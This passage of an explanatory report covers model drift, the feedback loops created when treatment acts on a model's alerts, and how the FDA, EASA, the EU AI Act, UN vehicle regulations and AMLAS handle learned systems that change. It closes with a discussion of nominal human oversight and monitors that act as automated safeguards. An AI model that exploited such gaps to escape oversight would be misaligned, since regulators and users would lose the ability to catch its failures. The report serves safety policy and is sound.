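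Reviewers may also miss the same problems as the software. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, a doctor who sees only the patient's conversation with the software will probably approve the same unsafe renewal. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the trial should require access to the patient's existing health records.

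### Models that get out of date

The best-known failure of a clinical model was in a system that only advised doctors. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, supplied a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan's hospital while raising alerts for 18 per cent of admissions. Hospitals had adopted it widely before anyone published a thorough independent test. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

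That was mainly a failure to perform as claimed at a new site. Performance can also drift at the same site as patients, equipment and habits change. Michigan's hospital had already switched the model off in April 2020, when the pandemic changed its mix of patients and led to too many false alerts.

More recent studies have measured how models perform when nobody retrains them. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated five years of predicting which children in an emergency department would need a hospital bed. It measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who needs a bed than to one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The unchanged model fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while a copy retrained every week fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. The unchanged model's error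 in predicting the number of beds needed each day rose from 2.7 to 10.6, while the retrained copy's error fell from 2.5 to 1.8.

Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly. In a six-year simulation of a similar model, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found an average AUROC of 0.875 with no retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. A hospital that retrains less often has fewer new versions to test.

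Both studies compared fixed schedules. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* instead recommends retraining when an alarm shows that performance has dropped below a set limit. It advises teams to check the incoming data for faults first, because a problem such as a change in medical coding may need only a small repair. Retraining on faulty data could make the model worse.

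An alarm can miss a model's decline if it monitors the wrong measure. In the six-year simulation, the unchanged model's predictions of bed numbers became much less accurate, but its AUROC was higher than it had been on its training data, so an alarm that monitored only AUROC would not have gone off.

The alarm also needs correct answers to compare with the model's predictions. An emergency department learns within hours whether a child needed a bed, but a clinic that uses IDx-DR usually doesn't learn whether the patients the device cleared were healthy. If the device's sensitivity fell from 87 to 80 per cent, an alarm with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm would need about 160 patients with confirmed disease to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. A clinic that saw one such patient a week would need about three years, and a specialist would have to examine the patients the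 device had cleared.

A rise in refusals is much easier to detect. If the share of patients without a result rose from 4 to 10 per cent, a similar alarm would need only about 90 patients and no diagnoses. This would reveal a dirty lens or a badly trained operator, but not an increase in wrong answers on good photographs.

### When treatment changes the data

Retraining assumes that new records show which patients were really at risk. They don't if doctors acted on the model's warnings.

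Suppose 1,000 patients have an abnormal blood test, and 200 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model flags all 1,000, doctors treat them early, and 20 develop sepsis. The hospital's records show a risk of 2 per cent for patients with the abnormal test. If other patients have a risk of 3 per cent, a model retrained on these records will associate the abnormal test with lower risk and stop flagging patients who have it. Doctors will then stop treating these patients early, and 200 in every 1,000 will again develop sepsis.

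An alarm and an update gate would not necessarily stop a model from getting worse when it is retrained on data that its own use has altered. If the model helps prevent the cases it predicts, it seems to predict far too many, so the alarm triggers retraining because the model is working well. The new model then looks more accurate because the gate tests it on records from a period when the old model was protecting patients. In a 2023 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this process with intensive care records and found that the retrained models lost specificity.

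Doctors' decisions can affect the data even before a model is in use. When Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) retested Epic's sepsis model at Michigan, counting only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis, it did about as well as guessing. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from data showing that doctors were already investigating, such as the tests they had ordered.

A related problem with diagnostic devices is that the cases they miss can go undetected. After IDx-DR refers a patient, a specialist examines the eyes and can correct a false alarm, but patients whom the device clears usually get no such examination. If the company retrained it only on confirmed cases, the device would learn to raise fewer false alarms but would have almost no examples of what it misses. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* makes the more general point that removing the clinician also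 removes the clinician's continual feedback.

Hospitals can reduce these distortions by recording which patients received treatment because of an alert and having specialists examine a random sample of patients the system cleared. For a sepsis model, the least distorted data would come from withholding alerts for some patients at random, but if the alerts work, some of those patients could die without them. A system that learned continuously from hospital records without any of these measures could become less safe while its test scores improved.

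### When refusing a case makes a system safer

IDx-DR, ChestLink and the Utah software each have a narrow task, can leave a case undecided, and send undecided cases to a person. IDx-DR also had thresholds fixed before its trial. Three systems are too few to show that this design makes a system safe, but each part of the design can be tested separately.

Results from the German hospital provide some evidence for keeping the system's scope of use narrow. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for one model of camera, and the hospital also used another. Staff failed to get a full set of images from 40 per cent of the 47 patients they photographed with the other camera, compared with 10.5 per cent of patients overall. The researchers did not assign cameras at random, so differences between patients may explain part of the gap.

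Refusals reduce errors only if the system refuses the cases it would get wrong. In Utah, doctors thought that 69 per cent of the requests the software referred to them needed a doctor, but objected to only 9 per cent of those it would have renewed. The software was therefore fairly good at identifying difficult requests. IDx-DR's refusals depend on image quality, so it can still give a confident wrong answer for a clear photograph of an unusual eye.

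The people who take over also need time for the extra work. A clinic that screened 20 patients a day and had the German hospital's refusal rate would have to find specialist appointments for seven of them, plus any others with signs of disease. The patients must then attend, and according to Abràmoff and colleagues, fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, which is why clinics wanted an automatic test.

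Referral works well for retinopathy because the disease usually develops over years, so most patients can safely wait for an appointment. But sepsis can kill within hours, so a system that referred a possible case instead of assessing it would need a doctor ready to take over immediately.

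## What regulators accept when a learned system changes

The maker of the retinal screening device IDx-DR changed it through a series of fixed versions, under a protocol it had given the FDA. US law now offers other medical device makers a similar arrangement. Aviation and road regulators handle changes differently, and their rules show what each thinks a developer can demonstrate in advance.

### Changes approved in advance

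A company that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. In December 2022, Congress created an exception called the predetermined change control plan. The company describes future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the FDA reviews these plans in all three of its main routes to market. According to the National Law Review, the FDA issued guidance on plans for AI in December 2024 and a final version on 18 August 2025.

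In that document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks for a three-part plan. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the parts as the planned modifications, the method for making them and an assessment of their impact. The company has to describe each modification specifically enough to test it, and say whether people or software will install it.

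The method covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it. The tests need acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and a version that does not meet them must not go into use. This part of the plan is therefore an update gate, which the FDA approves instead of approving each update. The law also allows the agency to set performance requirements for changes made under a plan.

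In the impact assessment, the company compares the device after each modification with the unmodified device, and considers the combined effect of the modifications. This guards against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated, although a later update can still pass even if it undoes earlier gains.

A company may need a new application if it makes a change that the plan doesn't cover, or makes a covered change without following the agreed method. For example, it could use a plan to retrain a retinal screening device for a second model of camera, but not to start diagnosing glaucoma with it. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too.

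A medical device may in principle change itself without anyone reviewing the individual change, but the evidence required could make frequent changes impractical. Suppose a company wants to retrain a retinal device four times a year, and its plan requires evidence each time that sensitivity is above 85 per cent. At IDx-DR's detection rate, each test would need about 730 patients with the disease. Using new patients for every update would take about 2,900 such patients a year, compared with 198 in IDx-DR's own trial.

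Predetermined change control plans are voluntary, and most AI-enabled devices still don't have one. The FDA had already authorised hundreds of these devices when Congress created the plans, and a company that doesn't intend to change its algorithm doesn't need one.

### Frozen models in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. Its March 2024 concept paper, a guide for companies to future rules, covers only models that are "frozen" when the agency approves them. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA says it does not permit models to learn during operations in certified environments. Developers have to retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented process. The new version is then monitored in service for any drop in performance.

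The concept paper also limits how critical a learned component may be. In aviation, software and hardware are assigned a development assurance level, from A for parts whose failure could be catastrophic to D for parts whose failure would have minor effects and E for parts whose failure would have none. EASA says it will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. Engineers can sometimes lower a part's level if an independent part backs it up, but EASA rules this out for learned components until it has more experience.

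EASA says it set this limit because there is not yet an agreed way to meet some of its harder objectives at the higher levels. The limit is also close to the most that testing can show. Failures with major effects, which correspond to level C, may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing that takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would complete in one year. The next class up allows at most one failure in 10 million hours, which the same fleet would need a century to show.

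Pai's airport sign detector would fit within these limits because its failure has only minor effects, but a learned system that landed an airliner without a pilot would fall outside them.

### Who has authority in the cockpit

EASA classifies AI systems by how authority is divided between the system and the person using it.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the person can perceive | Decides and acts |
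| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work | Oversees and can override at any time |
| 2B | Shares tasks that can change hands during the operation | Oversees and can override at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors remotely as a safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Nothing |

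Pai's system would probably count as Level 1 when it warns the crew, and as Level 2 if it braked by itself but let the pilot override it. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for systems that only analyse information in the background.

The 2024 paper covers Levels 1 and 2. A third version, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June 2026, adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning. A system can learn by trial and error in a simulator and be frozen before approval, so including reinforcement learning does not necessarily mean that an aircraft may keep learning in flight.

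Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 or 3A system to be approved before 2035, and no Level 3B system until 2050. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work.

These documents are not yet binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI, and a second proposal is meant to connect them to existing aviation law.

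### The unfinished aviation standard

Companies also need an accepted way to show that they meet such rules. For conventional aircraft software, they usually follow a standard for developing and checking it. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe set up a joint committee to write an equivalent for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe.

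A draft of ED-324 was open for comment from August to mid-September 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At the time of a 2025 slide presentation for an FAA meeting, the committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). But EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development in its annual report, posted in June 2026.

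ED-324 will leave gaps on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The committee's EUROCAE page lists a separate report on those gaps, with a target date of June 2027. ED-324 is also a process standard, so following it shows that a company worked carefully. Evidence that the network misses less than a stated share of signs has to come from the tests the company runs during that process.

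### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to many industries. It places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and a list of other uses, such as managing critical infrastructure. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so no regulator has yet had to decide what counts as compliance with them.

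Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a system to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life, and the provider has to state that level in the instructions. The Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate, so if a provider declared that its system finds 80 per cent of tumours, someone would still have to judge whether that is enough.

The same article allows for systems that continue to learn after release. Their providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the data the system later works from. The sepsis model that learned from patients its own warnings had protected illustrates this risk. But "as far as possible" is a weak requirement, because a provider could do its best and still leave a feedback loop that makes the system less safe.

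The Act's treatment of change resembles the FDA's. A high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, changes to the system or its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A provider that documented a range of expected performance would have difficulty claiming this exemption if learning took the system outside that range.

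The provider often carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the exemption may depend on a plan that no outside body has reviewed. The FDA, by contrast, reviews every plan before the company can use it.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

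These articles do not apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles. Instead, EU lawmakers and agencies must take the Act's requirements into account when they write the rules for each sector, so EASA is writing its own rules for aviation.

### Road vehicles

UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries outside the US apply, covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways while the driver does something else. It requires that the system not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its guidance defines "preventable" using a model of a competent and careful human driver.

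Suppose another car cuts in ahead of the automated car while travelling 20 kilometres per hour slower. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, which then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration due to gravity. The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres before the braking starts and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match. The automated car should therefore avoid a collision if the other car cuts in at least 10 metres ahead, and a collision at a shorter distance counts as unpreventable.

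This numerical minimum applies to one manoeuvre at a time and sets no limit on how often the system may misjudge what it detects. In Tempe, for example, Uber's system detected Elaine Herzberg but never correctly predicted her path. UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that relies more on a safety case and on audits of the manufacturer.

Under Regulation No. 157, the driver must be able to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to do so, the system must wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop the car, unless there is an emergency. A companion rule, UN Regulation No. 156, requires the manufacturer to have an approved process for managing software updates and to tell the authority about any update that could affect the car's approval. A car that rewrote its own driving software would be hard to fit into that process.

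Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety equal to or higher than that of "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, whom Waymo uses as its benchmark. But the Act gives no figure for it, and nobody publishes a death rate for careful and competent drivers. If that rate were half the US average of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would need 500 million miles without a death to show that its cars matched it, instead of the 250 million needed to match the average.

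The British Act makes a company responsible for each authorised vehicle and requires the company to ensure that the vehicle still passes the legal test after any change. Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge" who must take over on request. Others will have nobody on board who can drive, and a licensed operator will be responsible for the journey. Officials can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

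US federal law does not require regulators to approve vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. They don't need permission to update driving software, and the law does not forbid cars from learning while in use. Manufacturers must recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, as Waymo did for faults involving school buses and closed lanes. The regulator can therefore use evidence from real driving, but by then other road users have been exposed to the fault. States can add their own controls, and California used its permit system to ban Waymo from freeways.

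### How a safety case for a learned component works

Several of these schemes rely on a safety case. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. They illustrate it with a network that detects stop signs for a driverless car. They say AMLAS has supported guidance in defence, healthcare and the car industry.

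Engineers begin with scoping, in which they establish how well the detector must perform. They decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and divide by the number of signs it will pass in that distance. They also consider how many images the camera takes of each sign and how far ahead the car must start braking. In the example, the detector must locate a sign correctly in 95 per cent of images taken within 80 metres of it, and may report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent of images.

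A camera that takes 30 images a second could produce about 1,000 false detections an hour and still meet that second limit. The limit makes sense only if another part of the car requires several detections before braking, as the conventional software does in Pai's example.

In the requirements stage, engineers translate these needs into measures that a machine learning team can use. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, and require at least 0.90. A detector could reach that score without meeting the original needs. If it found 90 per cent of the signs, placed them perfectly and raised no false alarms, it would score 0.90 but miss twice as many signs as the scoping stage allows. This is why developers need to show, as Paterson and colleagues require, that the score satisfies the original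 needs.

The system must also maintain its score when conditions vary. The example lists four levels of rain, four of fog, four glare conditions, three levels of ambient light, three degrees of obstruction and three of damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations, some of which could not occur.

The data stage requires images that are relevant to the place where the car will drive, cover the listed conditions, have accurate labels and include enough examples of each kind of sign. In the example, the images came from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. The team also added artificial images of heavy rain because there were too few real ones. An assessor who wanted evidence for every combination would need far more images. It takes 59 images without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses fewer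 than 5 per cent of signs, so covering all 1,728 combinations would take about 102,000.

In the learning stage, the team trains many candidate models, selects the one that best balances missed signs against false detections, and records the reasons for its choices. Verification then tests that model on images the developers have not used. These deliberately include difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The team can also use formal verification to find how much simulated fog the detector tolerates before it falls below the required score. Like other proofs of local robustness, the result covers only the test images and the kind of fog simulated.

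The deployment stage checks that the detector still meets the car's safety requirements once it is connected to the real cameras, computers and brakes.

At each stage of AMLAS, the team fills in a template that links a claim to its evidence and states the assumptions behind the claim. A reviewer who doubts that artificial rain resembles real rain can see which claims depend on that assumption. Reviewers must still judge whether the evidence is good enough, and two competent reviewers could disagree.

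AMLAS covers supervised models trained before use. If the company retrains the detector, the evidence from the later stages no longer applies to the model in the car, and the team has to produce new evidence. The templates and the analysis of the car's needs can stay the same, so the second safety case takes less work than the first. If a detector changed itself every night, a person or program would have to rebuild the case every night.

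### Floors, changes and the power to intervene

| Scheme | Is there a numerical floor? | May the system change itself in use? | Who must be able to intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | Set for each device | Yes, within an authorised plan | No general rule |
| EASA guidance | For system failures; the applicant sets the network's targets | No | The user, at Levels 1 and 2 |
| EU AI Act | No; the provider declares the accuracy | Yes, with conditions | Overseers chosen by the organisation using it |
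| UN Regulation No. 157 | For some manoeuvres | Relevant updates go through the authority | The driver, on request |
| British Act | No; careful and competent drivers | Only if it still passes the legal test | A user-in-charge or licensed operator |
| US federal road rules | None for driving skill | No rule against it | No general rule |
| AMLAS | Set for each component | Outside its scope | Depends on the system |

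The FDA can be more permissive than EASA partly because the devices it regulates perform narrower tasks. A company can state in advance what would make a retinal test better, and check a new version on patients whose diagnoses are known. An aircraft system in continuous operation might undergo an important change during a flight, when nobody can check the new version before it acts.

The FDA and the EU allow a system to change only in ways described beforehand, so a system that found an unexpected way to improve would need a new review. The US road rules are the most permissive as written, but a recall depends on people noticing a failure and having the power to correct it.

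### Whether required oversight is real

The law can require a stop button and a trained person beside it, but that doesn't ensure the person will notice a failure in time. Uber had an operator in the driver's seat in Tempe, but she was watching a television show. A company could meet the letter of Article 14 with an overseer who approves hundreds of outputs an hour and rarely disagrees. The article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but in the trial that Sánchez describes, doctors who had been taught about AI still followed its wrong advice.

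Regulators know about this problem. EASA says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator could refuse to count an overseer who never has time to look. The best reply to the objection is therefore that nominal oversight breaks the rules and that regulators can test for it.

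Such a test would need only 29 staged failures to show with 95 per cent confidence that an overseer catches at least 90 per cent of failures, provided the overseer caught all 29. The result would overstate the catch rate if people are more alert during tests, but the test would still expose an overseer who catches only half. None of the rules described here sets a minimum catch rate, so whether anyone runs this test depends on the company or on the official who reviews its case.

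EASA's draft for Level 3 may offer another option. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of the draft, it would allow "delegated oversight", in which an independent system imitates a watchful person, with the aim of satisfying Article 14 even when no human is involved. Such a system would in effect be a run-time safeguard, and it could react faster than a pilot who has been idle for hours. It would also need its own evidence, particularly if it were a learned system that used the same sensors as the system it monitors.

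Meaningful human oversight is easier to achieve when people approve updates than when they watch a system work. An engineer reviewing a new version has days instead of seconds to decide, and can ask for another test. EASA's controlled updates involve people at this stage, while the FDA's plans involve them a step earlier, when the company designs the test that each update must pass.
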